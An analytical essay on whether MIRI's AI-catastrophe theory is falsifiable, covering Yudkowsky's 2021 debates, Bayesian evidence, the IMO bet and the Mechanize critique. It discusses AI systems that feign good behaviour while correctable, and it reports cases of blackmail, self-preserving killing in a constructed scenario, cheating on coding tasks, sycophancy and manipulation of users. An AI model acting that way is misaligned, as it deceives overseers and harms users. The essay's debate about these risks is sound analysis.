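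Yudkowsky's usual answer is that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. Barnett called this a cop-out, but other commenters gave good examples of it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, yet it is almost certain to have decayed after an hour. Barnett accepted that such cases exist. But he pointed out that there are strong theoretical and empirical reasons to expect chemical reactions to settle into predictable end states, and said he had seen no comparable argument for AI. Radioactive decay is also partly predictable along the way, since about half the atoms in a large sample decay in the first minute. Another commenter pointed out that a forecast of the climate in 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Someone who knows the endpoint should usually be able to predict something about the path, though not necessarily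 everything.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose views are a milder version of MIRI's, rejected the term "unfalsifiable". After discussing the matter with Barnett in person, he wrote that falsifiability is "a symmetric two-place relation". On this view, calling theory X unfalsifiable is only shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions. Y is then equally unfalsifiable, so the lack of a test is no reason to prefer it. Someone who still favours Y should say that Y seemed more plausible to begin with.

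Martin Randall disagreed, using the usual definition, on which a theory is falsifiable if some test could logically contradict it. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. Jesus's return would refute the second theory, but no finite wait could refute the first, so only the second is falsifiable in finite time. Kokotajlo replied that the first theory must give some probability, however small, to a return tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against it. He added that Randall's definition is too strict for science, because even the standard theories of cosmology give at least a tiny probability to almost any observation.

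They were largely arguing about a definition, as Randall said. Kokotajlo's version is more useful for deciding what to believe, because it requires people to name the rival theory. For example, GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky against Hanson but not against Ngo. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, so GPT-3's generality favoured Yudkowsky over him, and Ngo agreed. But Ngo also counted GPT-3 as some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that the ability to reason comes with the pursuit of goals. Randall's version addresses a problem that Kokotajlo's leaves out, which is that a theorist can avoid risk by making only vague claims. A theory that says the sky may or may not be green is compatible with any colour of sky, and that is a fault whether or not the theory has a rival.

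Barnett was partly complaining about this kind of caution. He said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo considered his own views similar to MIRI's, which suggests that two people can hold much the same theory even if only one of them has given others a way to check it.

### Weak evidence one way, strong evidence the other

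Critics of MIRI sometimes suspect a double standard, in which well-behaved AI counts for nothing and badly behaved AI confirms the theory. Some arithmetic shows how much of this is legitimate. All the numbers here are invented. Let *T* be the theory that very capable AI will by default pursue misaligned goals, and suppose someone gives it a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that present AI behaves well in some test with probability 0.8 if *T* is true and 0.95 if it is false. After good conduct, Bayes' rule gives

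*P*(*T* | good) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

After bad conduct, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05, so

*P*(*T* | bad) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.8.

Good conduct lowers the estimate only slightly, while bad conduct raises it a lot. This asymmetry is legitimate because the strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. The ratio is about 0.84 for good conduct and 4 for bad. Good conduct is also much more common, with an overall probability of 0.875, so its small reductions balance the larger but rarer increases, and the expected value of the new estimate is still 0.5.

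But the two ratios are linked. If good conduct is no evidence against *T*, it must be equally probable whether *T* is true or false. Bad conduct must then also be equally probable either way, so it is no evidence for *T*. Someone who says that good conduct by today's AI is no evidence about superintelligence can't cite bad conduct as confirmation, at least when both are possible results of the same test.

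Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, used the same principle against MIRI in the 2024 comments. MIRI seemed to have become more confident over the years. If observations caused this, he argued, other observations would have had to make it less confident, so the theory was falsifiable all along. Somebody replied that a mathematician can come to know a theorem without observing anything new. That is true, but Turner had limited his point to empirical evidence. If MIRI's confidence grew through reasoning alone, its researchers can't also cite AI progress as evidence for their theory.

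Yudkowsky has a good reason for thinking that the likelihood ratio for good conduct is close to 1. In his parable *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, the spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated promises with certainty to repay investors in two years. A doubter suspects fraud but can't say whether the scheme will collapse by then, and the spokesperson calls this theory unfalsifiable. Such a fraud pays out on time until it runs short of new money, so punctual payments hardly distinguish it from an honest business. Similarly, good conduct would hardly distinguish a trustworthy AI from one that behaved well only while people could still correct it. The doubter, however, can also check for fraud by asking to see the accounts.

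In the invented example, ten independent observations of good conduct would lower the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.15, and about eight would cancel one observation of bad conduct. But if the AI behaves well each time for the same reason, such as being too weak to gain from misbehaving, the observations are not independent, and the tenth adds very little to the first. A test in which the AI could gain from misbehaving and believed nobody was watching would distinguish the two theories much better.

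## What the forecasts said and what AI systems have done since

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky made several forecasts about what AI would and wouldn't be able to do. In many of them, he predicted that something wouldn't happen before the world ends. Such a forecast is falsifiable if it is clear enough, because the thing may happen while people are still alive to notice it, but nobody can confirm it, because nobody would be left to do so.

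### Could a text model learn deep patterns?

On 5 September, in his first debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he suspected "Stack More Layers alone" would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought training had not led GPT-3 to deep enough patterns.

Yudkowsky was more specific on 13 November, when he and Shah discussed AI systems that learn by debating each other. GPT models use a neural network design called the transformer. Yudkowsky expected that "unelaborated giant transformer stacks" trained on huge amounts of online text would not learn to reason about engineering as well as a smart human before the world ended. It wasn't clear to him that GPT-5 would ever find the deep patterns, even after further training on human judgements of its text. He said a transformer the size of a galaxy might find something, but he wasn't certain even of that.

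Yudkowsky imagined that another system would get there first: Living Zero, a fictional successor to the game-playing program MuZero that never stops learning. But he allowed that relatively small changes in architecture might mean that a system called GPT-5 was no longer just a stack of transformers, and then "bets might be off". He thought such a system would also go wrong in the ways that Living Zero does, because it would be learning the more powerful and dangerous kind of work.

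Shah thought that training on text would eventually reach the deep patterns, though probably too slowly to compete with other methods. He would be especially surprised if researchers couldn't find a reasonably simple scheme that reached these patterns while working entirely in text, such as imitating a human who reasons well. He also expected researchers to find a way for a model to spend more computation on harder problems, which they had tried to do for years without much success.

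This is close to what happened. In 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, with more steps for harder problems. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that ended in a correct answer. These models now write complex software and solve mathematical problems that most experts can't solve.

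Whether these models refute Yudkowsky's forecast depends on what "unelaborated" means. They are still built mainly from transformers, so if the word refers only to architecture, it doesn't clearly exclude them. But rewarding correct answers is different from the training he had described, which rewarded text that people like, and is closer to how MuZero learned to win games. Read literally, the forecast is probably still right, because developers did add something important to plain text prediction. But it was a poor guide to what happened. The models still work largely in text, where Yudkowsky had doubted that there was a gradual path to deep patterns, and Shah had named roughly the right kind of addition in advance.

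Using the hedge also has a drawback. If reasoning models contain deep patterns, they are doing the dangerous kind of work, and people should be seeing the failures Yudkowsky said would come with it. If they don't, shallow patterns can do more than he expected, and his premise that very hard tasks need deep patterns applies only to even harder tasks. Nobody can tell which is true without a better test for deep patterns. A system that proves new theorems isn't failing just outside its training data, so it passes the rough test Ngo and Yudkowsky had agreed on. But Yudkowsky had also said that a system with enough memory and search might prove a hard theorem without deep patterns.

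### Mathematics, science and nanomachines

On 25 September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky exchanged comments on a document in which Ngo set out his views. Ngo noted that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with far less generality than people had thought necessary. He expected this trend to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. He guessed that Yudkowsky did not expect this.

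Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was less fine with an AI designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make, which he called a different order of problem. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was for a long time perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A proof was found with AI in November 2026. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had said five years earlier that his view allowed it, but it isn't much of a success for him either, because he hadn't predicted it.

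Ngo came closer to making a prediction in another exchange with Yudkowsky, where he said in advance that mathematics is like Go and AI can therefore do it shallowly. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, but perhaps not as shallow as Go. He said he would be very surprised if keeping up with the far reaches of human mathematics was harder than developing nanotechnology. So far the order is as he expected, because AI has reached that level in mathematics and has not produced self-replicating nanomachines. But Ngo agreed about the order, so this doesn't favour either of them.

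Yudkowsky was also "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not write reasonable science papers that were actually correct. His answer was still largely "nope" for GPT-5, which he pictured as GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He couldn't rule out that people would find some way to produce such papers with shallow methods within five years, but he said this would still surprise him, calling it "an imaginable surprise".

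GPT-4, released in 2023, fulfilled the first of these forecasts. The second is harder to score because the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in 2025 included reasoning models and was not just a larger GPT-3. The five years ended in autumn 2026, by which time AI systems were producing correct new results in mathematics. Yudkowsky had set mathematics apart from science, so his critics can't simply count these results as the surprise. He had also said that if an AI did write good science papers, it might have learned enough shallow patterns to add up to deep ones. To refute him, critics would have to show that the AI was still shallow.

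Ngo asked at the time what it would mean if some later GPT could debate an economics professor and hold a reasonable position. Yudkowsky said that a system could do this by paraphrasing arguments it had read, without being able to do science. Ngo thought this was not unreasonable, but complained that it made it harder to find tests whose results they would predict differently. Yudkowsky also forecast that AI might pass restricted versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, but that it would pass the unrestricted version only after the world ended. Ngo asked how competent the judge would have to be and how many hours the judge would prepare. Yudkowsky didn't answer these questions in his comments on the document, and the forecast can't be scored without answers.

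Yudkowsky said GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it". He learned from GPT-3 that AI was progressing faster, and that GPT-3's task took shallower thinking, than he had expected. This did not persuade him that a GPT with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match a human. Ngo then asked what Yudkowsky had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before AGI. Yudkowsky said that nothing especially came to mind, and that his model did not imply he should know such things. In giving Amodei credit for an advance prediction, Yudkowsky used a standard he had resisted when Ngo applied it to him.

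### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did put a number on one forecast, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Yudkowsky gave a more than 16% chance that an AI would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, while Christiano gave less than 8%. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits.

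They staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If none did, the ratio would be only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so other people could reasonably change their minds less than this.

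In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached the gold standard on that year's IMO problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday. Under Christiano's post, one commenter thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the terms of the bet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, while another thought it qualified. Christiano and Yudkowsky did not formally settle the bet there, but Yudkowsky's forecast was clearly the better one.

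Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the gold was only incremental progress. Most of that year's problems were easy or of medium difficulty, and AI systems could already solve such problems, though less reliably. The one hard problem was among the three hardest since 2000, and the models failed to solve it. This was a fair reading in 2025, but since the Riemann proof it is of little use for judging what AI can do in mathematics.

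OpenAI also said that its model was not built for the Olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. In September 2021 Ngo had described an AI that trained on theorems and might be good at little else, and Yudkowsky's example of shallow mathematics was a program that learned proofs by playing against itself. The system that earned the gold was more general than those either man had described. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view that abilities tend to come together, but it isn't evidence about such a system's goals.

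The bet tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics, on which the two men differed only by a factor of two. They had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions too, but couldn't find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". Christiano offered 25% on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted that this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Anyone who expects everyone to die has this problem with bets. It leaves other people with less evidence about whether to believe the theory, though it isn't a fault in the theory itself.

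### What controllable systems can show

Shah's doubts were about goals, and none of this bears much on them. On 7 November 2021, he suggested that the crux might be Yudkowsky's claim that alignment has to work on the first try, because a failed attempt kills everyone. Shah agreed that if people build a superintelligence they can't control and have failed to align it, they die. But the claim could also mean that people will learn "approximately nothing" about systems they can't control from experiments on systems they can. Shah mostly disagreed with that, and said that if Yudkowsky believed it, that would explain much of his confidence.

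Shah could see reasons to believe it. A weaker AI might respond well to training only because it still lacked the core of general intelligence, or because it was misaligned and behaving well until it could safely stop. Progress might also be too fast for anyone to study the AI systems most like the dangerous one.

Yudkowsky answered that people do learn something from early failures. In 1955 a group of researchers proposed a summer project on AI at Dartmouth College. When it failed to produce strong AI, they learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AGI in 1957 instead.

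So Yudkowsky did not hold the extreme view. But his example covers only failure, and Shah also needed to know what success would show. If failing to align a weak system is evidence, succeeding must be at least slight evidence for the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky didn't say how strong that evidence would be, or how capable a system would have to be before success started to matter.

Shah had tried to get a testable claim from Yudkowsky earlier in the conversation. Yudkowsky had compared alignment optimists to first-time startup founders, who start out cheerful and become pessimistic when events prove them wrong. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they tried ideas and saw them fail. Yudkowsky replied that this time being proved wrong "kills everyone", and Shah dropped the offer. The bet would still have been possible, because ideas can also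 fail in the laboratory, where researchers would survive and could change their minds.

### Friendly AI and the office cookies

The same disagreement is central to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The response is by Barnett and two colleagues, who together founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The three argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and no testable ones about earlier systems. They don't ask for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof.

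Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They think the book's theory would most naturally predict such plots. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online appendix that friendly talk is weak evidence about what an AI wants, because its makers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, the second explanation is implausible.

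The comparison shows that friendly behaviour isn't evidence for a sinister explanation just because it fits one. But people trust the colleague's cookies because they have a lot of experience with humans, who rarely poison their colleagues. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI. The colleague also hasn't been through a process that rewarded handing out cookies whatever the motive. The LessWrong user S.K. adds that no known AI could yet survive without humans or take over, so a plot would gain it nothing. If so, both sides should expect to see no plots.

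Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares fit their theories to new evidence only after it arrives. The 2021 logs support part of this. Yudkowsky couldn't name a forecast of language models, and he had underestimated them. But in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he had told Shah that he expected an AI's abilities to carry over from safe tasks to lethal ones while its corrigibility would not. An AI that behaves well on safe tasks is consistent with that view. So this defence predates friendly chatbots, though he hadn't predicted them.

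The essay's other main objection is to the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky had used to explain why an AI's goals would differ from its training objective. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network, so Barnett and colleagues think it is more like a person's upbringing. For example, someone raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

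In the comments on a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader objected that developers can adjust every connection but don't know what each should be. They choose a fairly simple measure of success and let the algorithm set the connections, which gives them much less control than the essay suggests. This is a good reply to the claim about control, but training might still be more like upbringing than like evolution. Another commenter argued that the case for AI risk is logical, so it is silly to demand empirical evidence. But a valid argument still needs true premises, and how training shapes goals is an empirical question.

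Barnett and colleagues also argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. During that stage people can find problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, making its models far more obedient. This is evidence that developers can correct AI while its mistakes are survivable. In 2021, Shah had raised the question of whether such corrections would hold in an AI that could win a conflict.

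### Human drives or alien ones?

The appendix to the book does cite behaviour by existing AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
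- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say the list is just what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives", and not what one would expect if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and that all of it is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person.

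S.K. gives stranger examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok played Hitler after an employee had apparently only instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Few humans would respond to that instruction the same way.

The argument about labels is probably less important than it looks. An AI that learned from human text will tend to misbehave in ways people recognise, whatever its drives, so human-looking misconduct does little to distinguish the two theories. Neither side had said beforehand what an alien drive would look like. Human drives also wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous too. The six cases are better evidence against the idea that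 making AI nice is easy, though a list of failures doesn't show how often AI behaves well.

S.K. also cites an August 2025 investigation by Tim Hua, which is more informative because it compared models. Kimi K2 encouraged users' delusions least, and its makers had trained it on checkable tasks and its own criticism rather than on pleasing people. If that difference in training explains the result, the result fits both Yudkowsky's warning that an AI trained on human ratings will learn to exploit the raters' weaknesses and the view of Barnett and colleagues that developers get what they train for. It would also suggest that developers can get something better by training for something else.

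Yudkowsky had described this general kind of misbehaviour in advance. On 6 November 2021, he sketched for Shah a "vaguely plausible rough scenario" in which a scaled-up MuZero visibly starts trying to manipulate people. This causes an enormous fuss, but the developers can only hide the warning sign because they have no way to fix the underlying problem. The visible manipulation resembles the sycophancy and manipulation of 2025. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether developers could fix the underlying problem. OpenAI's success in making its models more obedient counts somewhat against his view, unless the models have only learned to hide the problem.

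Ngo, who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, also expected misbehaviour. In his September 2021 document, he predicted that arguments for taking alignment seriously would become much stronger as people discovered more compelling examples of misalignment. A commenter on the essay cites an even earlier example of cheating, from a 1998 paper published two years before MIRI was founded. Researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start and kept collecting the reward. When an AI cheats at coding today, it confirms what specialists in reinforcement learning already knew and gives little reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to Ngo's.
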